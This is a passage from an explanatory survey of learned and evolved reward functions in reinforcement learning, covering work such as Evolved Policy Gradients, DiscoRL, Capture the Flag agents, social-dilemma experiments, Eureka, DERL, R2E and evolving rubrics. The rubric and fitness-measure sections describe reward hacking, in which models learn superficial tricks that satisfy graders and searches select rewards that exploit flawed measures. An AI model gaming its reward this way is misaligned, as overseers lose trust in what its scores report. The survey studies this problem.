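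This method takes less memory and computation than a meta-gradient, and it works with learning methods that have no usable gradient. It is also noisier, because it has to estimate from many lives which rewards were helpful, whereas a meta-gradient shows how each reward changed the policy. The researchers did not compare the two methods directly, so the size of this disadvantage is unknown.

They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point, close a door or press a button. Each agent had only 4,000 steps, or eight episodes, to learn. During training, the outer loop scored the reward network with detailed rewards that people had written for each task. During testing, the network received only a signal for success or failure. Even so, agents with the learned reward succeeded more often than agents that trained directly on the detailed rewards. Agents with only the success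 signal made almost no progress.

The learned reward worked equally well when the door, button or target was in a new position. In a broader test, the researchers trained it on ten kinds of task and tried it on five others, such as opening a drawer and pulling a lever. New agents still improved, but they succeeded much less often than on the training tasks. The evidence is limited, with three training runs per learned reward, but it suggests that the network learned to guide an arm through familiar tasks rather than in general.

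### Learning the update rule itself

A learned reward goes into a learning algorithm that people designed, but other researchers let the outer loop change the algorithm too. In *Evolved Policy Gradients*, Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2018) evolved a loss function, which produces a number that the agent is trained to reduce. The function takes in the agent's recent situations and actions, along with the probabilities the agent gave those actions, so it can control both the size and direction of changes to the policy.

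The outer loop tried 64 random variations of the loss function at a time, trained new agents under each for a full run, and moved the loss function toward the variations whose agents performed best at the end. Because only final performance counted, exploring early on did not count against an agent. On several simulated robots, agents trained with the learned loss function improved faster than agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm. In most of these tests, they received no task reward, because the loss function already contained the information they needed about the task.

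The loss function also transferred to new goals. Houthooft and colleagues trained it on a four-legged robot whose targets were always to the right, and then put the targets on the left. New agents learned to go left, while an RL² agent kept walking right. The loss function transferred less well to longer training. When it was evolved for runs of 128 policy updates, agents learned well up to that point but collapsed if they kept learning. Nothing in the outer loop had penalised what happened after the 128th update. The researchers fixed this by starting some training runs from policies that earlier agents had learned, so that the loss function also had to work for experienced agents. Learning then continued for as long as they tested it, up to 1,536 updates.

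*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) describes a method for learning a whole update rule, including what the agent should predict. Most agents predict future reward, but this agent could make predictions whose meaning nobody had specified in advance. The rule was learned on simple tasks such as grid worlds and also worked on Atari games.

In 2025, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) extended this approach in *Nature* with *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Their "meta-network" receives an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change its policy and predictions. Many agents learn in different games under the same meta-network, and a meta-gradient adjusts it to improve their performance. The researchers call the resulting rule DiscoRL and trained two main versions:

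- Disco57 came from 57 Atari games. It reached an average score of 13.86 on them, leaving out the top and bottom quarters of the results, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). The usual scale for these games sets random play at 0 and a human player at 1. This beat earlier rules that people had designed.
- Disco103 came from 103 games, including two further collections. It did better than Disco57, and the researchers tested both on games that neither had trained on, such as the survival game Crafter and the dungeon game NetHack.

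Disco57 was trained on the same Atari games it was scored on, so that score is not evidence of transfer. The results on new games are better evidence, and they improved as the number and variety of training games increased.

Researchers have since tested where the rule's abilities come from. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, trained a version on 16 randomly generated environments instead of human-made games. It beat an untrained rule on all 26 test games, but Gaspard leaves open whether longer training would make it competitive. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports tests in Catch, a game about catching a falling ball, in which the actions or rewards changed partway through. On a small grid, agents adapted slightly faster without the extra predictions. On a larger grid, removing the predictions lowered the final score by 0.43 to 0.72 on a normalised scale. But removing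 them also lowered the score by 0.76 when nothing changed, so agents seem to need them to play the larger game at all, not specifically to adapt. These tests all involve a single agent, while *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) examines how Disco103 performs with a teammate that is learning at the same time.

DiscoRL changes how agents learn from the reward a game supplies, but not the reward itself. The outer loop evaluates the learning rule by how much of that reward the agents collect, so a better rule does not correct a misspecified reward.

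### What a reader can inspect

In the boxes experiment, the table of rewards showed that agents liked opening boxes. A reward network has no such table, but a researcher can give it an imagined history and read the reward it outputs. Zheng and colleagues did this in Random ABC by adding up the rewards along the paths to A, B and C in each episode. The totals showed the aversion to B and the plan to try both A and C before any new agent had acted on them. The same test could reveal a dangerous preference, but only if someone tried the right history. Key-Box alone has more than three billion possible situations, and the reward also depends on the order in which the agent met them.

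For the Atari games, Zheng, Oh and Singh could only summarise the learned rewards, by recording 100,000 steps of play and plotting the average reward for each action. The rewards varied widely from moment to moment, so the network did more than favour certain actions, but the plots do not show which on-screen events it rewarded. Pappalardo and colleagues' network can be examined in the same way, one history at a time.

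An evolved loss function is harder to interpret because it combines what an agent should seek with how fast it should change. Houthooft and colleagues compared the updates from one such function with those of PPO and found a correlation of about 0.5. They also saw sudden large updates when a robot detected that it was running the wrong way. These measurements describe how the agent learns but do not list what it is learning to value.

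Anyone can run Disco103 and study its predictions, because Oh, Kemaev and colleagues released its code and parameters. They found that some of these predictions signal upcoming large rewards or changes in how random the agent's choices will be. A short formula would be easier to check, but *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) reports that formulas do not scale well to rules with a memory or many inputs, and DiscoRL has both.

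## Evolved rewards in team games and social dilemmas

When several agents learn together, each agent's fitness depends on what the others do. A reward function that works well against weak opponents may work badly once they improve, and one that helps a group may harm the agent that has it.

### Capture the Flag

The AI company DeepMind evolved reward functions for agents that played Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Players can tag opponents to send them back to base. The agents saw only the pixels on their screens, and the maps changed from game to game.

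A game lasts 4,500 steps, so the final result gives an agent little information about which of its actions helped. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues gave each agent its own list of 13 rewards, one for each kind of game event, such as picking up the flag or tagging an opponent. They set the signs by hand, positive for good events and negative for bad ones, and drew the starting sizes at random between 0.1 and 10.

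Thirty agents trained at once, in teams of two. The rewards evolved as follows:

1. Each agent plays with and against agents of similar skill, and learns from its own rewards.
2. Periodically, the program picks two agents and estimates how often a team of two copies of one would beat two copies of the other.
3. If one agent is clearly weaker (the paper sets the threshold at 70%), it copies the better agent's policy, rewards and learning settings.
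4. The program may then raise or lower a copied number by 20%, with a probability of 5%.
5. The agent plays 1,000 games before the program can change its rewards again.

A 20% change never turns a positive number into a negative one, so evolution could adjust the size of an agent's reward for an event but could not turn it into a penalty. The agents also inherited trained policies, so these rewards were not innate values.

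The rewards shifted over the 450,000 games of training. Early on, agents got a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture both doubled. Agents also spent more time defending their base toward the end. This may be because defence matters more against opponents who are good at stealing flags. The agents' own skill was also improving, however, and a reward for picking up the flag is most useful to an agent that has not yet learned to do it. The experiment does not separate these two causes.

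To measure what the evolved rewards contributed, Jaderberg and colleagues trained other agents on the game's standard points. The table shows one comparison, in which pairs of trained agents collected flags on new maps without opponents.

| Training | Rewards | Flags per match |
|---|---|---|
| Against copies of itself | Standard points | 9 |
| In a population | Standard points | 14 |
| In a population | Evolved | 23 |
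| In a population, with a network that works at two speeds | Evolved | 37 |

The second and third rows differ only in their rewards, but the standard points cover just six of the 13 events and include no penalties. Some of the gain may therefore come from rewarding more events rather than from evolving the sizes of the rewards. A test with fixed rewards for all 13 events would help settle this. Agents rewarded only for the result of the game learned nothing.

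In *Capture the Flag*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) ran a tournament with 40 people. Teams of two people captured 16 fewer flags per game, on average, than teams of two agents. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and then only about 5% of the time. The agents had faster reactions than people, so the researchers trained new ones with a delay of about a quarter of a second. Strong players won 21% of their games against these agents, and intermediate players won 12%.

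Tests against outsiders matter because fitness in this search is relative. Every win for one team is a loss for another, so the average win rate in the population stays at one half however well the agents play. The search also selects agents only for beating strategies in the population. Two professional game testers studied the agents on a single map for six hours, worked out their preferred routes and then beat them consistently by avoiding those routes. When the maps varied, the testers won only 25% of games, even after 12 hours of practice.

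Bai and colleagues point out another weakness of this kind of training. It favours agents that are doing well now, so it can lose "late bloomers". It may discard a reward function after 1,000 games that would help only after 5,000, much as a meta-gradient computed over a short horizon favours quick gains.

### Winning, losing and cooperating at Pong

The same search can produce very different agents if the measure of fitness changes. Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang showed this in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021), using Pong, where two paddles hit a ball back and forth. They trained the right-hand paddle and divided the screen into three regions: behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles, and behind the agent's own paddle. At every step, the agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 depending on which region the ball is in, so there are eight possible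 reward functions. The function coded 100, for instance, rewards the agent only while the ball is behind the opponent.

The search used three measures of fitness: points scored, points lost, and the average length of play before someone loses a point. It started with three random reward functions. After each round of a million training steps, it removed the worst function for each measure and added new ones, until one function was left for each measure.

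The table shows how the survivors performed over 100,000 test steps, after nine million steps of training. Muszyński and colleagues also trained an agent that received a reward only when it scored.

| Reward function | Survived for | Points scored | Points lost | Steps per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Winning | 505 | 385 | 112 |
| 000 | Losing | 0 | 1,374 | 73 |
| 110 | Cooperating | 161 | 286 | 223 |
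| Reward for scoring only | (comparison) | 482 | 289 | 129 |
| Random moves | (comparison) | 65 | 975 | 96 |

The reward function selected for losing gives no reward at all, so its agent had nothing to learn from. The agent still lost more points than random play, perhaps because it kept repeating the same move. Agents trained with four other reward functions had lost slightly more points by the end. One of these functions was 001, the obvious choice for a designer who wants an agent to lose. The choice among the five was nearly random. For cooperation, the search also ranked 110 above 010, although their average scores were practically equal.

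The measure for winning counted points scored but ignored points lost. By that measure, 100 beat the ordinary reward for scoring, 505 points to 482. But the ordinary reward produced a larger margin of victory, 193 points to 120. A designer who wanted an agent that wins matches would have selected the wrong reward function, even though the search worked as specified.

"Cooperation" in this experiment only means that one paddle keeps the ball in play. The agent gives up nothing for the other player.

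### Evolving concern for other players

Teammates in Capture the Flag win or lose together, so an agent that helps its teammate also raises its own fitness. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, studied the harder case of social dilemmas, in which each player gains by being selfish but everyone does badly if all are selfish. They used two games with five players, in which each apple is worth one point:

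- In Cleanup, apples grow only if the water supply is clean. Waste keeps building up, and an agent has to leave the apple field to remove it. Cleaning earns no points.
- In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and never grow back once a patch is bare. An agent gains by picking quickly, but the group gets more if everyone leaves some apples.

Players can also tag each other. The tagger loses one point and the tagged player loses 50, so agents can use tagging to punish selfish players.

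Each agent learned from its own points plus an evolved reward. To calculate the evolved reward, the program keeps a running total e of each player's recent points and updates it at every step:

e ← 0.975e + points just received.

An apple eaten 40 steps ago still adds about 0.36 to this total, so the program can compare players who eat at different times. A small neural network with only 14 adjustable numbers converts all five totals, with the agent's own first, into a reward. Changes to these numbers add or subtract 0.1, so a liking can turn into a dislike, which could not happen in Capture the Flag.

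The agents updated their policies after at most 100 steps, while the reward networks evolved only after about four million steps of play. By then, the effects of neglecting the water or stripping the trees had shown up in the score. Selection can turn these delayed effects into an immediate reward for an agent, for example when another player eats.

Whether this worked depended on how the program grouped the agents. The scores are points per game for all five players together.

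| Reward network | Choice of players | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | 0 | 400 |
| None | Cooperators with cooperators | About 0 | About 400 |
| One for each agent | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| One for each agent | Cooperators with cooperators | Very high | Very high |
| One shared by all five | Random | About as high | About as high |

The group scores 400 in Harvest if everyone picks apples as fast as possible. The two successful arrangements did about as well as a hand-designed reward that penalises inequality between players.

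### Selection between individuals and between groups

An example with invented numbers shows why the grouping matters. Suppose an agent that cleans gives up 20 apples but adds 40 to the field, and the five players share those 40 equally. The cleaner gets 8 back, so it ends up 12 apples worse off, while the group as a whole gains 20.

- With random groups and separate reward networks, an agent that likes cleaning scores 12 less than it would have otherwise. Selfish agents are just as likely to have helpful partners, so they do better on average and the liking for cleaning disappears.
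- If cleaners play only with cleaners, each gives up 20 apples but gets 8 from each of the five cleaners, for a gain of 20. Selfish agents play together and gain nothing, so the liking for cleaning spreads.
- If all five players share a reward network and the program scores it by the group's total, a network that makes everyone clean raises the total by 100. Selection favours it even with random partners.

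Suppose a player who cleans gives up C apples and adds B apples for n players to share. Selection on individual scores favours cleaning only when B/n is greater than C, whereas selection on group totals favours it whenever B is greater than C.

Matching cooperators with each other helped only when agents had reward networks, which let evolution change what they learned from. Agents without these networks still learned only from their own apples, which presumably taught them to stop cleaning.

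It also relied on a reliable measure of cooperation. In Cleanup, the program counted how long each agent had spent cleaning. In Harvest, it ranked agents as more cooperative if they earned less than the average, so agents that were just bad at finding apples would also rank as more cooperative. Shared networks avoid this problem, but they require someone to give all the players in a group the same values and measure the group's total earnings.

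Judging by the evolved networks, the two games seem to require different kinds of concern for others. In Cleanup, agents mostly needed to find it rewarding when other players received rewards. The Harvest networks combined two large weights with opposite signs, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this more complex reward kept other players from taking too many apples.

A prosocial reward that evolved in groups whose members share it could be misspecified elsewhere. In the example above, one cleaner among four selfish players would lose 12 apples, and the others would exploit it no less if it got better at cleaning. Players' scores can also differ widely when the group total is high. Equality was lower in Cleanup than in Harvest, even when the group scored well.

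The agents also knew one another's points exactly, which real agents usually don't. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) instead trained agents to predict their own rewards and use these predictions to estimate how well others were doing. The agents learned to cooperate in three games, including versions of Cleanup and Harvest. However, the researchers designed the agents' concern for others, so the results do not show that it would evolve under the same conditions. The method also estimates the reward the observing agent would get in another player's place, so the estimate may be wrong if that player has different needs.

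Cooperators can end up together without anyone sorting them. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024), thousands of simulated agents in a large grid world evolved to feed their relatives. The agents could tell their own offspring from other infants, but the program had no other rule specific to relatives. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* describes a related test with 64 agents that could not recognise each other and were given a designed reward for helping genetically similar agents. These agents cooperated more when they interacted mostly within their own genetic group.

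### Selection among language-model agents

Recent experiments apply selection to agents built on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The experiments evolve the agents' instructions, strategies or written rules and keep the underlying model fixed. What evolves combines goals with advice on how to act, so the results are only indirect evidence about evolved reward functions.

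In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a game in which one player can give resources to another, who receives twice the amount. The better-scoring half survived each generation and passed on advice. According to *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), cooperation rose over ten generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell with GPT-4o, and did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports differences among newer models too. Gemini 2.5 Flash populations ended up aggressive in up to 77% of runs that started with an uneven mix of strategies. GPT-5.4 Mini populations became cooperative in 70% of runs with one style of prompt.

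Such trends do not have to come from selection, because a model that rewrites instructions may have a tendency of its own. Pilgrim and colleagues tested for this with populations of 20 agents that solved arithmetic problems:

| What the market did | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy after 25 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fined wrong answers | 37% | 94% |
| Charged for the length of the output | 37% | 10% |
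| Nothing, with random replacement | 38% | 67% |

Accuracy seemed to rise even without selection, though with ten runs this could be chance. The market paid the same for right and wrong answers, but charging for length still made the agents less accurate, because agents that wrote less also made more mistakes. The agents did not know the payment rules and received no feedback, so they could not have planned this.

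Group size also matters. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write selfish and collective strategies, then simulated users who copied whichever kind earned more. In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over and the population did badly. This is likely because contributors get less back in larger groups. In one of the games, a player can keep one unit or contribute it, and contributed units are doubled and shared among everyone. A contributor gets back half a unit in a group of four but only 1/32 in a group of 64, where it loses almost the whole unit. Small random groups also vary more by chance, which gives cooperative agents more opportunities to meet.

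Selection can also act on a whole group of language-model agents, much as it did on the shared reward networks. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, evolved written rules for simulated societies and scored them by the welfare of the whole society. For comparison, telling agents to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249, while rules that Claude 4.5 Opus wrote with knowledge of the objective scored 0.332, so good intentions towards others were not enough for agents to coordinate well.

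Selection for a group's success does not necessarily favour treating outsiders well. In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026), two factions take turns evolving rules against the other's latest version. The researchers can score a faction by its own result or by its lead over the other. Suppose both factions score 0.6, and one finds a rule that lowers its own score to 0.5 and its opponent's to 0.3. Selection for the faction's lead would keep this rule, even though selection for its own score would reject it.

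## Searching over reward programs, by genetic programming and by language model

A researcher can learn what a reward network favours only by testing it on one imagined history after another. A reward written as a formula or a short program is easier to check, because a person can read it. A search can also produce such programs, if it has a source of new candidates to try. In 2010 the candidates came from random variation, but since 2023 they have mostly come from large language models, which write reward functions as they write any other code.

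### Evolved formulas and weights

Genetic programming is an evolutionary search over programs. It runs each program, keeps the ones that do well, and makes new ones by swapping parts between them or changing parts at random. Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) applied it to reward functions in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*.

*Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) reports early results from using genetic programming to search for reward functions. Niekum used the grid world with food, water and thirst in which Singh and colleagues had already tested thousands of reward functions. Genetic programming was not limited to their coarse list of numbers, and with only hunger and thirst as inputs it found a reward function whose agents ate more. When Niekum added the agent's position as an input, the search fell behind for about ten generations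 and then found a slightly better reward function. He also added random numbers as inputs, which slowed the search only a little. This suggests that the evolved programs soon stopped using them.

Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, kept the reward formula fixed and searched only for its weights. They used four movement tasks for simulated bodies, each with an existing hand-written reward. Each reward was a weighted sum of up to four parts: progress, penalties for effort and for impacts, and a bonus for staying alive. They trained up to 1,000 agents per task, each with different weights, and scored them by distance travelled or height reached. With one of the two learning algorithms they tried, the best agent on the hardest task, a running humanoid, scored 489% better than one trained with the hand-written weights and carefully tuned learning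 settings.

Faust and colleagues had difficulty choosing a fitness measure for a humanoid that had to stand up. Few agents reached the full height of about 1.4 metres, so a yes-or-no measure would have given the same score to an agent that lay flat and one that had risen to one knee, leaving the search with nothing to select on. Height distinguishes these agents, but it is a proxy for standing, and agents selected for height rose only to a stable crouch. Selecting for the total of the original hand-written reward instead produced the only agent that stood up fully, but that agent kept falling over and standing up again.

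### Eureka

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had a language model write the whole reward function. They used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and the search worked as follows:

1. The program gives GPT-4 a short description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, without its reward function.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions in Python. Each returns its separate parts as well as the total.
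3. A new agent trains on each reward function that runs without errors.
4. The program scores the trained agents by the task's own fitness measure and picks the best reward function.
5. It writes a summary of how each part of that reward, and the fitness score, changed during training.
6. GPT-4 reads the summary and writes 16 new versions of the best reward function.

Each task had five searches of five rounds each, which produced up to 400 reward functions per task. In one example, a robot hand had to turn an object, and GPT-4 made the reward for correct rotation fall more steeply with error, capped another part of the reward, and added a penalty for spinning too fast. The summary in step 5 helps because a single score does not show which part of a reward is at fault. Without the summary, the average score on one set of nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

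Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot, comparing its rewards with those written by the researchers who designed the tasks. They report that Eureka outperformed the human rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because it matches the 24 tasks on which they describe Eureka as equal or better. Eureka was at a disadvantage because they kept the learning settings that suited the human rewards, but it could choose from hundreds of tested candidates.

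They also measured each agent at ten points during its training and used its best score. An agent that learned the task and later drifted into other behaviour would still have scored well, so the results provide little evidence about the effects of these rewards over a longer run.

Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones. In a few cases the correlation was negative, but the agents trained on Eureka's rewards still did much better than those trained on the human ones. Eureka did best when it started from a human reward, even a poor one. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less good at combining them.

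### Training the model that proposes rewards

GPT-4 learned from Eureka's searches only through the text in its prompt. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the model that proposes reward functions. Its method, DERL, uses a small language model, with half a billion parameters, to combine a few ready-made measurements into a formula. The agents that learn from the formula are also language models.

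Agents in text-based worlds are scored on four measurements. The first, g₁, is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. The others, g₂, g₃ and g₄, are the agent's average step scores in the first, middle and last third of its attempt. A simple rule scores each step by checking whether the action fits the purpose the agent gave for it, such as exploring or planning.

In each round, the proposer writes eight formulas and eight agents train, one on each. The program then tests the agents on a validation set of tasks kept out of their training. In the next round, the proposer is more likely to write formulas whose agents beat the group average and less likely to write the others. This estimates by trial and error what a meta-gradient would calculate by differentiating through the agent's updates.

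Cheng and colleagues tested one version that searches for a single formula and another that picks a new formula for each stage of training. After the search, a new agent trains with the chosen formula or sequence. The table shows success rates in a simulated household and in a world of school science experiments, averaged over four training runs.

| Reward | Household, familiar tasks | Household, new kinds of task | Science, familiar tasks | Science, new kinds of task |
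|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 76.6% | 29.7% | 21.1% | 10.9% |
| Average of all four measurements | 88.1% | 30.5% | 37.9% | 18.0% |
| Best hand-designed step reward | 89.1% | 56.3% | 46.9% | 26.5% |
| DERL, one formula | 91.0% | 65.0% | 47.7% | 30.1% |
| DERL, a formula for each stage | 91.8% | 76.4% | 98.2% | 31.3% |

Changing the formula at each stage doubled the success rate on familiar science tasks to 98.2%, but made almost no difference on new kinds of science task. The agents did not learn during these tests, so the results measure how far their trained behaviour transferred. Training a new agent on the new tasks with the same formulas would test the reward function itself, and that agent might do much better.

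In mathematics, adding rewards for the right format and for numbered steps raised scores on a set of school problems by up to 3.9 points but lowered them on harder problems by up to 4.2. DERL's formulas raised scores on both sets. When agents trained on both, the single-formula version scored 87.0% on the school problems and 60.2% on the harder ones, compared with 82.6% and 58.8% for rewarding correct answers alone.

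To find out whether training the proposer helped, Cheng and colleagues gave three proposers the same number of trials on the school problems:

| Proposer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| DERL's trained model | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o, prompted as in Eureka | 77.2% |
| DERL's model without training | 76.5% |
| No search, correct answers only | 75.8% |

The trained model's proposals improved over seven rounds, while GPT-4o's did not. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might match the trained one.

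Much of what the proposer learns is to avoid useless formulas. In one household run, the average validation score of its formulas rose from 0.44 in the first round to 0.87 in the fourth because it stopped writing ones that failed. The best formula's score barely improved, from 0.895 to 0.898. That gain is smaller than the variation due to chance, since one formula that the proposer wrote three times in a single round scored 0.875, 0.893 and 0.879. The single-formula search also takes a lot of compute, with 40 to 128 training runs before the final one.

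### Three roles and a pool of the best rewards

*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) again uses a language model that does not learn between rounds, and aims to organise the search better. Eureka builds each round on the best reward from the round before, so one bad round can lose a good design. R2E keeps the five best reward functions found so far in a "Global Elite Pool". A new reward function replaces the worst one in the pool if it scores higher.

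After a first round without roles, the same model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, works under three different prompts:

- As the Explorer, it reads two rewards from the pool and has to write one that works differently.
- As the Guardian, it makes small changes to the best reward so that training is steadier, for example by capping a part that can grow very large.
- As the Evolver, it combines the best reward with another from the pool and changes a few details.

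Each round produces 16 reward functions. The Explorer writes 12 of them in the second round, but by the fifth and last round the Guardian and the Evolver write all 16. On one task with a robot hand, the Explorer's rewards scored an average of 4.9, compared with 18.8 for the Guardian's and 17.7 for the Evolver's. The Explorer's failures can still be useful if they lead the search to a design that the other roles can improve.

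Chang and colleagues tested R2E on 14 robot tasks against human-written rewards, Eureka, REvolve and RF-Agent. R2E had the highest average result on every task. REvolve, by Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2025), normally uses human feedback for goals that are hard to put into numbers, but here it ran on automatic feedback. RF-Agent searches through a branching tree of reward designs. All the automatic systems used Qwen3-Max.

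For six of the tasks, the researchers give an average on a scale where 0 is an agent rewarded only by the sparse task signal and 1 is an agent with the human reward. The last column is calculated from their results for five of those tasks, excluding opening a cabinet.

| Reward designer | Average of six tasks | Average without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
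| REvolve | 1.85 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R2E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

The cabinet has a large effect on the average because the human reward did badly there. Agents trained on the human reward scored 0.123, while R2E's agents scored 1.0, which counts as 8.1 on this scale. Without the cabinet, R2E still comes first, but its average advantage over human rewards falls from 149% to 36%.

The advantage also depends on R2E's settings. With eight rewards in the pool instead of five, its score on the cabinet would have been 0.74, below RF-Agent's 0.82. The researchers compared pool sizes on some of the tasks used for the main results, so five may suit other tasks less well.

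### Rubrics that change during training

A robot simulator can check whether a cabinet is open, but no similar check exists for whether a research report is good. Developers who train language models on open-ended tasks therefore often use a rubric, a list of criteria such as "cites evidence for each claim". A second model, the judge, grades each answer against the rubric, and the grade becomes the reward.

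A fixed rubric can stop working as the model improves. *EvoRubrics* (2026) explains that strict criteria may give every early answer the same low score, which teaches the model nothing. The model may also learn superficial tricks that satisfy the criteria without improving its answers. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) addresses saturated rewards, where the rubric no longer separates better answers from worse ones.

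Researchers have responded by letting the rubric evolve along with the model. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) did this in *DR Tulu* for a research assistant that searches the web and cites what it finds. Later methods differ in when and why they change the rubric:

- *EvoRubrics* trains a rubric writer alongside the model within every training step, so that the criteria become finer as the answers improve.
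- *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution* changes the rubric only when the rewards have stayed saturated for some time, and goes back to training the model once the rubric stops improving.
- *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the model's mistakes to revise the criteria but preserves what the original rubric was meant to require.
- *RubricArmor* (2026) simulates attempts to game the rubric and repairs it before training begins.

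*RubricArmor* criticises the methods that adapt during training because they can respond only to tricks the model has already used. Its own repairs depend on how well the simulation predicts the model's future tricks. Adding criteria also creates a risk. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that each extra part of a reward gives the model something new to exploit.

These searches also lack an independent fitness measure like those in the robot experiments. A rubric that separates answers well is useful only if it ranks them correctly, which depends on the judge. A judge can be accurate on ordinary answers and wrong on the unusual ones that training produces. Similarly, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that a low average error in a learned reward model does not guarantee good behaviour, mainly because training moves the agent into situations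 unlike those in the data. *MetaRubric* addresses part of this problem by testing its results with three stronger judges on separate questions. This is a better check than the training score, but the stronger judges may share some of the first judge's mistakes.

### Rewards that suit one learner

A search tests each reward function by training agents with a particular learning algorithm. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked whether the best reward for one algorithm is also good for others. They ranked 5,196 reward functions in a version of the food and water world by how much agents ate during training, then changed one learning setting and ranked the functions again.

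The two rankings had little in common. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, the correlations were between 0.04 and 0.12. In a smaller test with 107 reward functions and four learning algorithms, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one reward function, agents ate about 232,000 meals in total under one algorithm and 107 under another. Part of this difference may come from how fast the agents learned, because the totals include meals from early in training, but a reward that makes learning too slow is still a bad reward for that learner.

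Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning to design a reward for this world. Of these, 22 tried several rewards and settled on one that was valid in at least the easier layouts. The researchers counted 15 of the 22 as having overfitted, because one of their earlier rewards did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test makes overfitting easy to find, since any of a person's earlier rewards could beat the final one with any of the three algorithms. The researchers also discarded the algorithm each person had chosen, so the final reward may have been the best one for that person's own agent.

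The automatic searches have the same weakness. Eureka trained all its agents with one algorithm and fixed settings for each task, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that how well a reward works depends on these choices. The weights that Faust and colleagues evolved also differed between algorithms. For a simulated walker selected by distance, the weight on the cost of effort was 0.98 with one algorithm and 0.05 with the other. Each weight came from a single search, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

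Overfitting becomes a problem when a designer keeps the reward but replaces the learner. A search could guard against this by averaging each reward's score over several learners, but this would require more training runs.

### The fitness measure still comes from people

In Eureka, DERL and R2E, language models write the rewards, but people supply the measure that ranks them. R2E's agents never receive this measure, so they can't learn to exploit it directly, but the search can still select rewards that lead them to exploit it. For example, if a measure of running counts only speed, the search will favor a reward that produces a fast but dangerous run.

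Ma and colleagues found a mild case of this. They repeated the search for a reward program that would make a humanoid run, but replaced the automatic summary of each attempt with a person's description of what was wrong. The resulting agent ran a little more slowly than the one selected for speed, but its gait was safer and steadier, and a large majority of 20 viewers preferred it.

The main results for DERL and R2E would not reveal a problem like this. Cheng and colleagues tested their agents on new tasks, and Chang and colleagues repeated training with different random seeds, but both used the same kind of success measure as in the search. A reward that exploited a flaw in that measure would have scored well in the final test too. So there is little direct evidence on how often recent searches of this kind find such rewards.

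*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) presents LEARN-Opt, which also automates the performance measure, generating it from a description of the task and the system. This saves work, but an error in how the language model interprets the task can then enter both the reward and the measure that is supposed to test it.

### What a reviewer can learn from the code

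Some mistakes are visible before any agent trains. One of DERL's first formulas was

g₁(g₂ − 1)/2 + 2(g₃ + 1)(g₄ − 1)/3.

Since g₂ is at most 1, completing the task can lower the reward but not raise it. Agents trained on this formula completed none of the validation tasks. Cheng and colleagues recommend inspecting automatically generated rewards before using them, and the short formulas make this practical.

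Checking a longer reward program takes some arithmetic. In one R2E task, two robot hands have to lift a pot. An early reward function gave up to 0.5 for keeping the pot still and up to 2 for bringing it to the goal, but the goal reward fell very steeply with distance. If the pot starts 0.4 units from the goal, lifting it by 0.1 raises the goal reward by only about 0.06, while moving it at a quarter of a unit per second lowers the reward for stillness by about 0.2. An agent would therefore lose reward at first by lifting the pot, and no agent in the first round succeeded.

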